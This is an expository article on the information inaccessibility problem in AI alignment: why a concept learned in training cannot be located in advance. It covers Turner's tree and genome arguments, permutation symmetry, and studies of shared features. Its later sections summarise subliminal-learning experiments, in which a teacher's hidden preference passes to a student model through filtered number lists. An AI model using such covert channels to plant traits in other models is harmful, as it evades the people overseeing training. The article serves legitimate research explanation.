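# The information inaccessibility problem: why a learned concept has no address known in advance

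## The tree example and the argument built on it

The information inaccessibility problem is a difficulty in giving goals to systems that learn. A neural network acquires its concepts in training, and nobody can say beforehand where in the network a particular concept will end up or what form it will take. Someone who wants to define the system's goals in terms of those concepts before training therefore has no known location to refer to. Alex Turner described the problem in July 2022 in *Human values & biases are inaccessible to the genome*, a post on the internet forum LessWrong. He applied it to an engineer who wants an AI to value trees, and to the human genome, which influences what people want and fear although it is complete before they have learned any concepts. Turner inferred that genes cannot directly make a person afraid of death.

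The subject is part of AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend, though much of the evidence comes from neuroscience.

### Networks, world models and concepts

An artificial neural network is a large calculation built from simple parts called units. Each unit holds a number, its activation, which changes with every input. The units sit in layers. The first layer takes in the raw data, for instance the brightness of each pixel in a photograph, and the last layer gives the output. A unit in between takes the activations of the layer before it, multiplies each by a connection strength (also called a weight), adds up the results and passes the sum through a fixed function *f*, which might simply turn negative numbers into zero. For a unit *j* with inputs *x*₁ to *x*ₙ:

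*a*ⱼ = *f*(*w*ⱼ₁*x*₁ + *w*ⱼ₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ⱼₙ*x*ₙ + *b*ⱼ)

Here *a*ⱼ is the activation, the *w*'s are the connection strengths and *b*ⱼ is an adjustable offset. The activations change from one photograph to the next, but the connection strengths stay the same, so whatever the network has learned must be in them.

Designers choose the network's architecture, meaning how many layers and units it has and which units connect to which. They set the connection strengths to random numbers, a step called random initialisation, and let training determine the final values. The training algorithm compares the network's output with the output the designers want, changes every connection strength slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this many times.

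A network that has to predict or act on its surroundings may learn a world model, which is knowledge of how the world is and behaves that the network uses to predict. A concept is a learned pattern within the world model that is active when the network represents a given kind of thing, such as trees. The pattern may be the activation of one unit, the activity of a group of units, or a direction, which is a weighted combination of many activations (such as 0.6 times one, minus 0.3 times another) whose total is high when a tree is present and low otherwise. A fixed address is a unit, group of units or direction that somebody specifies before training, without seeing what the network learns.

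Brains differ from artificial networks in many ways, but neurons correspond roughly to units, and synapses, the junctions between neurons, to connections.

### An AI that values trees

Suppose an engineer wants to build a capable AI that values trees for their own sake. She could define the goal on the camera input, whose layout she knows, but a rule that counts green pixels would give a green wall a high score. A smart AI will eventually have a much better concept of a tree than any rule she could write for pixels, so she wants to use that concept. She plans a utility function (a rule that scores states of affairs, with higher scores for better ones) that returns the number of trees represented in the AI's world model.

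In Turner's version the AI is a recurrent policy network. "Policy" means that the network chooses actions, and "recurrent" means that it carries a list of activations, its hidden state, from one moment to the next as a kind of running memory. Say the hidden state is a list of 4,096 numbers. The engineer's function then has the form

utility = number_of_trees(hidden state)

and she sits down to write the part called number_of_trees. She needs to know which of the 4,096 numbers have to do with trees and how to turn them into a count. Before training, none of them has anything to do with trees. The connection strengths are random, the activations that result from them correspond to nothing in particular, and the program has no tree concept to connect to.

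She knows that training will probably produce the concept, but this does not help her yet because she does not know which learned circuits will hold it or how they will encode it. The number of trees might be a single activation that rises with each additional tree. It might be spread over hundreds of units, or the network might represent every tree separately and keep no total. Code that works for one of these arrangements returns nonsense for the others.

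Turner assumes that the AI will learn a reasonably human-like concept of a tree, so the problem does not depend on AI systems having strange categories. Even if the AI's concept exactly matched the engineer's, she still could not fill in the blank line in her program.

### The genome and the concept of death

A genome is also a specification that exists before learning starts. Natural selection might favour genes that make people fear death, but a circuit that triggers fear when a person thinks about death would need an input that tracks those thoughts. The human world model is probably in the cortex, the brain's outer layer, which Turner thinks probably starts out with something like random connections. If so, a newborn has no concept of death for the circuit to monitor, and the genes carry no information about where the concept will form ten years later. As support, Turner mentions that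 even the broad area of the brain that handles language varies from person to person, though this is rather coarse evidence and only about location.

The claim is about direct specification, Turner's term for genes building circuitry that fires when, and only when, a person is thinking of a given thing. He lists eleven cases in which he infers that genes cannot do this. They include detecting that one is thinking about one's family, about cheating on a partner or about seeking power, that someone else has higher status, and that one faces a sunk cost (money or effort already spent, which tends to keep people going with a bad project). A reader of popular evolutionary psychology might suppose that many of these abilities are innate, and Turner says he used to picture genetic influence on values and biases this way.

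A comment on *The heritability of human values*, an October 2022 critique of Turner's ideas, points out that people have about 25,000 genes, while the brain has something like 100 trillion synapses, so genes cannot list the brain's connections one by one. This is a weaker point than Turner's. A single detector for thoughts of death might need only a few connections, and 25,000 genes could surely specify those if it were known in advance where those connections should go. Turner's argument is that this is not known in advance.

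### Where the idea came from

Turner was a postdoctoral researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI at UC Berkeley when he published the post, which *The heritability of human values* dates to 7 July 2022. He says he would not have had the insight without several discussions with Quintin Pope, then a doctoral student in computer science at Oregon State University. The two were developing shard theory, an account of how human values form through learning, and the post was one of the essays that led up to it.

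Turner also relates the post to an earlier one by Steven Byrnes, *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, the thirteenth part of a series on the safety of brain-like AI. Byrnes divides the brain into a Learning Subsystem, whose useful content all comes from learning, and a Steering Subsystem, the genetically specified hypothalamus and brainstem. Asterisk's *The sweet lesson of neuroscience* describes the Learning Subsystem as the part that develops a model of the world, generates plans and predicts how well they will work. Byrnes places innate drives in the Steering Subsystem and asks how they access anything in the learned model.

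Byrnes's example, in the version he revised in March 2025, is an acquaintance called Rita, who says something about politics that implies she thinks he is stupid. The remark stings because people have an innate drive to feel liked and admired. But everything he knows about Rita, politics and the implications of remarks is a pattern of firing in his world model, a huge unlabeled data structure that he learned during his lifetime. Byrnes rules out two quick answers. One is that the genome wires "these particular neurons" to the drive, which doesn't explain how genes could single them out. The other is that a learning process discovers the connection during life, which doesn't explain what signal the process would use to determine that the connection is right. He calls this a symbol grounding problem, in which the learned concepts are symbols that something has to connect to the reactions they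 should trigger.

Byrnes and Turner draw different conclusions from the same obstacle. Byrnes is confident that the innate drive exists, so he concludes that there must be a solution and looks for it. He acknowledges that one could instead conclude that no solution exists and give up the assumption that the cortex learns from scratch, but he does not think that is right. Turner takes the difficulty of wiring a value to a learned concept as evidence that genes probably don't do it, and that human values must arise less directly.

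The phrase "inaccessible information" has an older use. Christiano (2020), in *Inaccessible Information*, considered a model that accurately predicts what a person, Alice, will say next. The model may contain a detailed representation of Alice's thoughts, yet nobody can simply ask it what she is thinking and trust the answer. Christiano calls information accessible if people can check it, either directly or with the help of other accessible information, or if the simplest model that outputs some accessible information also outputs it. All other information is inaccessible. People can check a prediction of what Alice will say against what she does say, but they have no such check for a prediction of what she thinks.

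Christiano's notion of inaccessibility differs from Turner's, as the tree example shows. The number of trees in a photograph is accessible in Christiano's sense, since anyone can count them and train a network to report the number. Before training, however, the engineer still cannot say where the network will keep its concept of a tree. Turner's problem is that, until the network is trained, there is no place to attach something, whereas Christiano's is that the answers cannot be checked, even after training. *Introduction to inaccessible information*, a later explanation of Christiano's idea, comes closer to Turner's usage when it applies the term to the latent information inside a model, which may be hard to extract. The shared wording suggests that Turner took the phrase from this discussion, but his post names Byrnes and Pope, not Christiano, and his argument does not rely on Christiano's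 definition.

### The argument in steps

Turner wrote his argument as a short essay. Laid out as premises and conclusions, it runs roughly like this:

1. A learning system's concepts come into being through training, and before training the network contains none of them.
2. Before training, nobody can say where in the network a given concept will lie or how the network will encode it.
3. Before training, nobody can write an algorithm that will examine the trained network and reliably read the concept off.
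4. To attach a value directly to a learned concept, one must supply in advance either the concept's address or an algorithm that finds it.
5. Therefore nobody can, before training, attach a value directly to a learned concept.
6. The genome stands to the concepts of the brain as the engineer stands to the concepts of the network, because the cortex probably learns its world model from a random start.
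7. Therefore the genome cannot directly specify circuitry that responds to thoughts of death, family, status and the like. What it hardcodes is comparatively simple: the architecture, the learning rules, some reward circuits and the settings of learning in different regions.

Turner does not state the fourth step explicitly, but the fifth does not follow without it. The fourth step can be challenged, because a designer might arrange the training so that the concept forms in a chosen place, with no need to predict its location or search for it. The sixth step is stronger than the conclusion requires. Turner notes that learning from scratch is a sufficient condition, which he finds likely, and that human values could be inaccessible to the genome even if the cortex had some structure at birth. He also hedges most of the steps with "probably", so the argument is about what is likely.

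### Three claims that need separating

The argument contains three claims that are easy to run together:

- Claim A, no fixed address: before training, nobody can name the place in the network where a given concept will be.
- Claim B, no search procedure: before training, nobody can write a rule that inspects the trained network and reliably picks out the concept, wherever it lies.
- Claim C, no direct attachment: neither engineers nor genes can tie a value directly to a learned concept.

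Claim A would be false if separately trained networks all kept their tree concept in unit 512. Claim B would be false if a single rule, written beforehand, found the tree concept in one newly trained network after another. Claim C would be false if either A or B were false, or if designers could choose a concept's location in advance.

Claim A does not entail claim B. To see this, suppose that the engineer, before training, puts aside a hundred photographs with trees and a hundred without. She then writes the following rule: when training is over, show the network all two hundred, and for each unit *j* compute

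score(*j*) = average activation of *j* on the tree photographs − average activation of *j* on the others

and pick the unit with the highest score. The rule mentions no location. If the units of the trained network were shuffled and renumbered, it would settle on the same unit under its new number. The engineer may be as ignorant as she likes about where the concept is going to form, and the rule may still find it. Not knowing which shelf a book stands on is no obstacle to someone who can read the spines.

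The rule may also fail. The highest score might go to a unit that responds to green things or to outdoor scenes. Or the network might have spread the concept over so many units that no single one stands out, in which case the engineer should have searched for a direction. Experiments are needed to find out whether rules of this kind work and how dependably, because uncertainty about the concept's location does not settle either question.

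The entailment does hold the other way. "Look at unit 512" is itself a very simple rule that one can write down before training, so if no rule finds the concept reliably, no fixed address does either. Claim B is the stronger of the two, and it is the one claim C depends on.

Turner asserts both claims. In his summary he says that the concept of death "probably will not form at a predictable neural address", which is claim A, and concludes from this that genes cannot directly make people fear death. In the tree example he says that we probably cannot write, before training, an algorithm that will reliably extract the AI's count of trees from the hidden state, which is claim B, because we have no idea which circuits will encode the concept or how they will encode it. Not knowing which circuits will encode it supports only claim A, but not knowing how they will encode it does bear on searching,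 because any search has to assume something about the form of its target, as the engineer's rule assumed a single unit. However, an assumption about form can be much looser than an assumption about place, and Turner does not show that every workable assumption would fail. He seems to have noticed this gap. In an appendix he argues against a circuit that checks a predictable location for the concept of a person, then allows that checking a location is only one way to build such a detector. He thinks it implausible that evolution found another way, but this is a judgement of likelihood that evidence could strengthen or weaken.

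### What Turner does not claim

His example is about what an engineer can write before training. An engineer who trains and studies the network before writing the utility function is in a better position, and the argument gives no reason to think she couldn't find the tree concept. The parallel with the genome is loose here, because an engineer can stop partway through, inspect the network and add new code. Genes cannot add instructions in response to what a particular child has learned, and any search they carry out has to follow a rule that was present at conception.

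Turner also doesn't deny that genes influence values. He says the genome indirectly helps specify the entire adult brain, including its concepts, just as engineers indirectly specify a trained network through the training algorithm and the data. This indirect influence can be very strong, but it doesn't give the engineers a way to tell when the AI is representing a tree, or give the genome a way to detect thoughts of death. The "comparatively simple" machinery of the last step is simple in a relative sense, as the code for a machine learning experiment is simple compared with the network it produces but may still be long and intricate.

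Some things inside a brain do have fixed addresses. The genome determines where the retinal ganglion cells, which carry signals from the eye to the brain, lie. Turner readily accepts that genes could build a detector for cute faces, connect it to these cells and have it release reward when it fires. Such a circuit responds to a pattern of light, so it would fire at a good drawing of a baby as well as at a baby. But a person's concept of a family member covers people who are out of sight, on the telephone or long dead. Most people still care about their families, and Turner leaves it as an open puzzle how they come to do so if no circuit can detect the thought of a family member.

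## Why random initialisation leaves the address open

Claim A is that nobody can say where in a network a concept will be before the network is trained. It is the part of Turner's argument that we can check mathematically. Turner offered it as a plausible assumption, but for ordinary artificial networks it follows from how designers initialise and train them, and the proof takes only a few lines.

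### What an address is

A small network is enough to make the idea exact. It has two inputs, three hidden units (units between input and output) and one output:

*y* = *W*₂ *s*(*W*₁*x*)

Here *x* is the list of inputs. *W*₁ is a table of the connection strengths from the inputs to the hidden units, with one row per unit, and *W*₂ lists the strengths from the hidden units to the output. The function *s* turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the others unchanged. Suppose training has produced the rows (1, 1), (1, −1) and (−1, 1) in *W*₁, and *W*₂ is (2, −1, 4). For the input (2, 1), the hidden units' weighted sums are 3, 1 and −1, which *s* turns into the activations (3, 1, 0), and the output is 2×3 − 1×1 + 4×0 = 5.

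One can now define the three kinds of address exactly, for a layer of *n* units:

- A single unit is an index *j*, and the reading at that address is the activation *a*ⱼ.
- A set of units is a list of indices, and the reading is some function of the activations at those indices.
- A direction is a list *v* of *n* weights, and the reading is *v*₁*a*₁ + *v*₂*a*₂ + … + *v*ₙ*a*ₙ.

A single unit is also a direction, with one weight of 1 and zeros elsewhere. The small network shows why other directions are needed too. Its first unit gives the sum of the two inputs, provided the sum is not negative. No single unit always gives their difference, because the second unit outputs zero whenever the difference is negative and the third outputs zero whenever it is positive. But the direction (0, 1, −1) subtracts the third activation from the second, which always gives the difference.

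We can compare a guessed direction with the right one by scaling both to length 1, multiplying them entry by entry and adding up the products. The result is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if the directions are the same and 0 if they are at right angles.

### Reordering the hidden units

Now move the first hidden unit to the end of the list, taking its incoming and outgoing connections along.

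| | Original order | New order |
|---|---|---|
| Rows of *W*₁ | (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) | (1, −1), (−1, 1), (1, 1) |
| *W*₂ | (2, −1, 4) | (−1, 4, 2) |
| Activations for input (2, 1) | (3, 1, 0) | (1, 0, 3) |
| Output for input (2, 1) | 5 | 5 |
| Activations for input (1, 3) | (4, 0, 2) | (0, 2, 4) |
| Output for input (1, 3) | 16 | 16 |

The output is the same for every input, not just these two. Let *P* be the permutation matrix that does the reordering, a table of zeros and ones with a single 1 in each row and column. Its transpose *P*ᵀ reverses the reordering. The new network has *PW*₁ in place of *W*₁ and *W*₂*P*ᵀ in place of *W*₂, and its output is

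*W*₂*P*ᵀ *s*(*PW*₁*x*) = *W*₂*P*ᵀ*P* *s*(*W*₁*x*) = *W*₂ *s*(*W*₁*x*)

*The Empirical Impact of Neural Parameter Symmetries, or Lack Thereof* (2024) identifies the first of these equalities as the key step. The equality holds because *s* acts on each unit separately, so reordering the units before applying *s* gives the same result as reordering them afterwards.

Three units can be arranged in 3×2×1 = 6 orders, and *n* units in *n*! orders. *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) gives the same count for the redundancy of a hidden layer. For a layer of 4,096 units, the count has about 13,000 digits. Each order gives a network that does the same thing, so if one of these networks has a concept of a tree, they all do, at different addresses.

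The same work describes a further freedom in the size of an activation. In a network with this *s*, one can double all the connections into a unit and halve all those out of it without changing the output. Doing this to the first unit of the small network would change its activation from 3 to 6. An engineer who had guessed the right unit, but assumed that an activation of 3 meant three trees, would still get the count wrong.

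### From symmetry to chance

That a concept *could* be anywhere does not yet make every place equally likely. Training might favour unit 512 for some reason. To rule this out, write *w* for all the connection strengths at the start, *Pw* for the same strengths with the hidden units reordered, and *T*(*w*) for the trained network that results from *w*. The derivation needs two conditions:

- Equal starts: *w* and *Pw* are equally likely as starting points.
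- Equal treatment: *T*(*Pw*) = *P T*(*w*), which means that reordering and then training gives the same network as training and then reordering.

The condition of equal starts holds whenever designers draw a layer's connection strengths independently from one distribution, as they usually do. Equal treatment depends on the training rule. Gradient descent, the standard method, calculates how the error would change if each connection strength rose slightly (the gradient), then moves each strength in the direction that reduces the error. Piven, Eitan and colleagues (2026) illustrate the effect of reordering in *Permutation-Equivariant Flow Matching for Alignment-Free Neural Weight Generation*, using the error *w*₁² + *w*₂². At (1, 2) the gradient is (2, 4), and at (2, 1) it is (4, 2). Swapping the strengths swaps the gradient, so every later step is swapped as well.

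They show that this holds for stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which uses a small batch of examples at each step, and for Adam, a popular variant that adapts the step size for each strength separately. The result requires that Adam's running records start at zero, that its settings be the same for all interchangeable units, and that the stopping rule not single out particular units. Yang, Poggio and colleagues (2025), in *Topological Invariance and Breakdown in Learning*, also include both methods in a broad class of rules that treat units alike.

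Piven and colleagues prove that, if both conditions hold, training is as likely to produce a particular network as any reordered copy of it. Claim A for single units follows. Suppose the trained network has exactly one unit for trees. For every outcome in which the tree unit is unit 7, there is an equally likely reordered copy in which it is unit 3,012. The two places therefore have the same total probability, and so do any other two. With 4,096 places, each has a probability of 1 in 4,096, and no method of choosing a number in advance can improve on that. If ten units carry the concept together, a unit named in advance has a 10 in 4,096 chance of being one of them, and the chance of naming all ten correctly is about 1 in 4×10²⁹.

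If every direction in a space of 4,096 dimensions is equally likely to be the right one, the squared cosine between the right direction and any guess averages 1/4,096. With the guess as the first axis, the cosine is the first entry of the right direction, written as a unit vector. The squares of that vector's 4,096 entries add up to 1 and are equal on average, so each averages 1/4,096. The root-mean-square cosine is therefore 1/64, or about 0.016. Fewer than one guess in a billion would reach a cosine of 0.1.

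But reordering alone does not make all directions equally likely. It gives the 1/64 figure for a guess of a single unit, but no reordering changes the direction that averages all the activations in a layer. An engineer could name that direction in advance and know that it had the same meaning in every reordered copy. It would probably make a poor tree detector, since it measures only how active the layer is overall.

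For all directions to be equally likely, the network must have rotation symmetry, the freedom to turn the axes by any angle. Hidden layers of the kind above lack it. Rotating the sums (1, −1) by 45 degrees gives (1.41, 0), which *s* leaves unchanged, but applying *s* first gives (1, 0), which rotates to (0.71, 0.71). The symmetry does exist, at least in principle, in the residual stream of a transformer, the architecture behind today's language models. This stream is a running list of numbers that each layer reads from and adds its own results to. *Content based privilege transformer residual streams* starts from the observation that rotating the stream and the connection strengths together would leave the function the model computes unchanged.

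### A search does not need the number

The derivation applies to guesses that name a location, but not to rules like the engineer's, which pick a unit by its behaviour, whatever its number. In the small network, the rule "pick the hidden unit most active on the input (2, 1)" picks the same unit before and after the reordering, even though that unit moves from first to third.

The same goes for a search that returns a direction. Suppose the engineer uses the whole list of scores on her photographs as a direction *d*, instead of picking the unit with the highest score. In a rotated copy of the network, the rotation *R* turns every activation *a* into *Ra*, so her rule returns *Rd*. The reading of *Ra* along *Rd* equals the reading of *a* along *d*, because rotating two lists of numbers together preserves their lengths and the angle between them. She gets the same tree detector, good or bad,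 whichever copy she has. The odds of 1 in 4,096 are therefore no evidence against claim B's critics, because a rule that works on one copy works on all of them.

### Where the symmetry breaks

Real networks have features that reordering does not touch, and these give an engineer some information in advance.

The engineer may know the seed. If she repeats a run with the same seed, data and arithmetic, the tree concept will end up in the same place. Its address is then computable in principle, but the only general method known is to run the training, and by then the network is already trained. She could run it once, find the tree unit, write its number into the utility function and run it again. This gets round the problem if she can do two identical runs. But the number would come from inspecting what the network had learned, so it is not a fixed address in the sense of claim A, and any change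 to the data might make it wrong.

A reordering moves units only within a layer. In a network with 32 layers of 4,096 units each, someone who could predict the tree unit's layer would improve the odds of guessing the unit from 1 in 131,072 to 1 in 4,096. That is a big gain, but it doesn't tell them which unit in the layer it is.

Many image networks are convolutional, which means they apply the same small filters at every position in the picture. Each filter produces a map of where its pattern appears. *Symmetry Induces Structure and Constraint of Learning* (2023) mentions that swapping two filters changes nothing in such a network. The layout within each map and each filter stays fixed, though. The engineer can therefore say beforehand which units will respond to the top left corner of the picture, but not which filter will respond to tree bark.

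Input and output positions are fixed too, and the proof by Piven and colleagues covers only the hidden units. If designers train a network to label photographs and reserve output 7 for trees, they know where to find its classification of trees. They have a good address because they decided what the output should mean and supplied labels. The engineer in Turner's example wants the richer concept inside a world model, where nobody has reserved a place for it.

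Designers can also treat units unequally. Piven and colleagues give the example of a fixed dropout mask, which switches off the same units throughout training, so that only reorderings that preserve this pattern leave the setup unchanged. Gradient routing, a method that controls which parts of a network learn from which data, is an attempt to treat units unequally on purpose.

The training rule can favour some directions over others even when it treats all units alike. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (2023), Elhage, Lasenby and Olah of Anthropic investigated why the individual coordinates of the residual stream are special in practice, although theory suggests that they should not be. They ruled out two possible causes, the rescaling step between layers and the computer's rounding of numbers, and provisionally attributed the effect to the Adam optimiser. *Adam optimizer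 causes privileged basis in transformer* uses a thought experiment to explain why Adam differs from SGD in this respect. If a network's parameters are rotated before training and rotated back afterwards, SGD produces the same network as it would have without the rotation. Adam produces a different one, because it adjusts its steps separately for each coordinate. Diego Caples adds in an online discussion that nothing in SGD opposes features that lie along an axis, but a random start is very unlikely to produce one because there are so many other directions.

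Adam makes some axes stand out, but this has little effect on claim A. Adam still treats the axes alike, so it gives no reason to expect a concept at coordinate 512 rather than coordinate 513. It helps more with a search after training, because the individual coordinates become a sensible place to look first.

### What a shared start preserves

Two networks may start from the same connection strengths but learn from different data. This case falls between a fully known training run and an unrelated one. Experiments on subliminal learning, which Alex Cloud and colleagues first reported in 2025, suggest that such networks can have a good deal in common.

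*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes a procedure in which a language model, the teacher, is instructed to love cats and then continues lists of three-digit numbers. The experimenters discard every answer that contains anything except numbers and separators, and train a second model, the student, on 10,000 of the remaining answers. When they ask the student questions such as what its favourite animal is, it often names cats, although it was never shown the instruction. Li, Ying and colleagues (2026) repeated this in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an openly available model. The original model named cats in 3.1% of 2,000 answers. A student trained on the teacher's numbers named them in 91.1% of answers when the teacher had been given the instruction, and in 2.9% when it had not.

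Cloud and colleagues did not find the effect between independently initialised models. A smaller experiment by Li and colleagues, using a design from Cloud's group, shows the dependence on initialisation more clearly. They used MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and a network with one hidden layer, ten outputs for the ten digits, and some extra outputs that stand for nothing. The teacher learns to classify digits, and since all its outputs depend on the same hidden layer, the extra ones change too. The student trains only on images of random noise, learning to reproduce the teacher's extra outputs on them. A student that started from the same connection strengths as the teacher then classifies 75.16% of real digits correctly, while one that started from different strengths gets 9.52%, about what guessing would achieve.

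A short calculation shows why a common start helps. Let Δ be the change that training made to the teacher's connection strengths, and let the table *J* record how much each extra output changes when each strength changes. As long as Δ is small, the teacher's extra outputs differ from those of the untrained student by *J*Δ. A gradient step that reduces this difference changes the student's strengths by η*J*ᵀ*J*Δ, where η is the step size. To see whether the step goes the teacher's way, multiply it by Δ:

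Δ · η*J*ᵀ*J*Δ = η |*J*Δ|²

The right-hand side is a sum of squares times a positive number, so it cannot be negative. When the student learns to match the teacher's meaningless outputs, it therefore also moves towards what the teacher learned about digits, or at worst gets neither closer nor further away. Strictly, the calculation covers only a first small step. In *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, Kitkana and Arora (2026) measured the agreement between the two directions over a whole training run and found it weak but consistently positive. If the student and teacher start from separate random initialisations, most of the difference between them comes from those unrelated starting values, so the calculation no longer applies.

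The student's failure does not demonstrate claim A, because the order of its units cannot be the cause. Shuffling the teacher's hidden units would leave all its outputs unchanged, and the student learns only from those outputs, so it would do just as well. Networks initialised separately must therefore differ in more than the order of their units. If anything, this supports Turner, who maintained that an engineer knows neither where a concept will be encoded nor how.

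The evidence from language models is less clear. "Shared initialisation" there usually means that the student starts from the same fully trained model as the teacher, not just the same random weights. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) separated the effect of the random start from that of training, using small Pythia models that differ in their random start, the order of their training data, or both. They trained two of these models themselves after finding that published models with supposedly different random starts had the same one. The table gives the share of students that named the teacher's favourite animal with a higher probability than any student in the control group, and the median gain among those students.

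| What teacher and student share | Students above every control | Median gain among them |
|---|---|---|
| Everything (same model) | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Random start only | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Data order only | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |

Starting models from the same random initialisation has an effect that lasts throughout training, but most of this effect disappears when the models see the data in a different order. In another model family, OLMo, sharing an initialisation gave no advantage when the training data differed. The median gain was 2.1 points for models with the same initialisation but different training data, and 2.5 points for models that shared neither.

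Subliminal learning does not require a shared start, although earlier results suggested it did. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that teacher and student need the same internal structures, and that they must start out alike if training on similar data does not produce those structures. Such training may sometimes be enough. Alternatively, part of the signal may travel through the outputs, which have fixed positions. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's lists with random numbers that matched only how often the teacher used each number, and in Pythia these still had 40–92% of the original effect on students of the same model. Transfer through the outputs would not require any hidden unit to have the same place in both networks.

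Researchers also disagree about how robust the phenomenon is. Nief and colleagues found that it disappeared when they trained all of the student's connection strengths instead of just a small add-on, but Tang and colleagues did obtain it with full training. Nief and colleagues also found that it often depended on using the same standing instruction in training and testing. The digit experiment is firmer evidence that a random start matters, though its network is tiny.

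### When there is no single place

The odds of 1 in 4,096 apply only if a single unit represents trees, and often none does. In distributed coding, a concept is a pattern across many units, each of which contributes a little. If the concept's direction is spread evenly over 4,096 units, each unit has a cosine of 1/64 with that direction, no better than a random guess. Someone who inspected the units one at a time could conclude that the network had no concept of a tree, even though the right weighted sum of the units would detect trees reliably.

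Li and colleagues found something similar in Qwen. They trained students to match the internal activity of a cat-loving teacher on only a few of its 3,584 coordinates, chosen at random. The students named cats about 88% of the time with 500 coordinates, 50–63% with two to five, and about 6% with one, compared with 90.1% for the teacher. Almost any handful of coordinates carried some of the preference, so it makes little sense to ask which of them contained it. But Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, found that one direction accounts for much of the effect. When they reset a student's activity along that direction to its value in the original model, more than half of the acquired behaviour disappeared. The findings are compatible because a single direction can have small entries in thousands of coordinates. A preference for cats is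 not quite the same as a concept of cats, but it shows the kind of arrangement an engineer has to deal with.

Through superposition, a network can also represent more concepts than it has units, by giving them directions that are not at right angles to each other. Three concepts fit into two units if their directions are 120 degrees apart, so that each pair has a cosine of −0.5. When only the first concept is present, the readings along the three directions are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and a function like *s* removes the negative ones. When two are present, the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, which is still usable. When all three are present, they cancel out and every reading is 0. The scheme therefore works if the concepts seldom occur together, which is true of most concepts. In 4,096 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine of only about 1/64, so a network can fit in many more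 than 4,096 directions before they interfere badly. As a result, a single unit takes part in many unrelated concepts. Researchers use sparse autoencoders, among other tools, to separate the overlapping directions after training.

Even the direction that represents a concept may not be unique. If two units always have the same activation, reading the first, reading the second and averaging the two use three different directions but give identical results. Training gives no reason to call any one of them the true address, and their results could differ later on an input that activates the two units differently. The network may also represent trees in several layers, along a different direction in each, or use one pattern for the sight of a tree and another for the word. In that case the tree concept has no single place, and the engineer has to decide what she wants to read before she can look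 for it.

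## What separately trained networks have in common

If the engineer trains her AI twice, from two random starts, and finds the tree concept in the first network, its unit number there won help her find it in the second. But if both networks have learned much the same concepts, she can look in the second for whatever behaves like the tree concept in the first. How well this works depends on how much the networks share. Researchers have measured that overlap by training one architecture several times on the same data, changing only the seed.

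### Pairing up units

Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015), in *Convergent Learning*, trained four networks on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Their accuracies were nearly equal, between 58.65% and 58.84%. To see whether the networks also worked alike inside, the researchers showed them the same photographs and computed the correlation between each unit in one network and each unit in the same layer of another. The correlation is 1 if two units rise and fall together, and about 0 if they are unrelated. In the first layer, 17% of units had no match in the other network with a correlation above 0.5. The figure was 37% in the second layer, 63% in the third, 92% in the fourth and 75% in the fifth.

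A unit without a partner may still represent something the other network has learned. One network might use six units to cover the variety of human faces where another uses five, leaving one of the six unmatched. The researchers therefore also tried to predict each unit from a weighted sum of several units in the other network. They needed an average of 4.7 units in the first layer and 2.5 in the second. The predictions were poor in deeper layers, for reasons they did not fully understand. They concluded that the networks learn the same subspaces (a subspace is the set of all combinations of a few directions) but divide them into different individual directions.

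In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) similarly compared five language models that differed only in their random seeds. They ran 100 million tokens (words or pieces of words) through the models and found each unit's best match in each of the other four. They averaged the correlations of these matches, subtracted the average they got when matching against random mixtures of units, and called a unit universal if the result was above 0.5. In GPT2-medium, 1,253 of 98,304 units (about 1.3%) were universal, compared with 4.16% in GPT2-small. Many of the universal units have a clear meaning. For example, one is active when the previous token contains a comma, and another is active in medical text. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) adds that such units appear early in training, that over 80% of them stay universal from one training stage to the next,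 and that the model's predictions get worse without them.

The correlations in these studies are computed directly from the networks' activations. A unit's best match tends to lie at a similar depth in the other network, which helps the engineer somewhat in deciding where to look, but she still doesn't know the unit number. The low percentages are less discouraging for a search than they look, because they count only concepts that have a unit to themselves in every network, and because the cut-off of 0.5 is arbitrary, as Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge.

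### Differences that come from the tool

If concepts are directions rather than single units, researchers have to find the directions before comparing them. Many use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to break the first network's activity down into a long list of directions, called features. An autoencoder also starts training from random weights, so two trained on the same network can learn different features.

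Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, measured this disagreement by keeping the language model and the data fixed and changing only the autoencoder's seed. They counted a feature as shared if its closest match in the other autoencoder had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with it, both in the weights that detect the feature and in the weights that write it back. Two autoencoders with 131,000 features each, trained on a layer of Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of them. For a smaller model, Pythia 160M, the figure was 42%, and even with nine autoencoders, about 35% of the features appeared in only one. Each comparison used a single language model, so these figures measure how consistently autoencoders find the same features, not how many concepts two language models share.

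Later work suggests that autoencoders can be made more consistent. In *Position*, Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) reached a score of 0.80 on language-model activity with TopK autoencoders, which limit activity to a fixed number of features at once. Their score is the average cosine of matched pairs, so it can't be compared directly with a count of pairs above 0.7. Findings about TopK autoencoders also partly conflict. Paulo and Belrose found them more dependent on the seed than an older type, whereas Song and colleagues found them much better at recovering features in artificial data where the right answer was known (0.97 against 0.63).

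In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026), Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs, but few features were near that average. Many reappeared in nearly every run, and a smaller group almost never did. These unstable features tended to respond to fragments of words or punctuation, and removing them made little difference to the model's predictions. Together, they spanned much the same subspace in every run. Li, Yosinski and colleagues had found a similar pattern in the networks themselves, where the same subspace recurred without the same individual directions.

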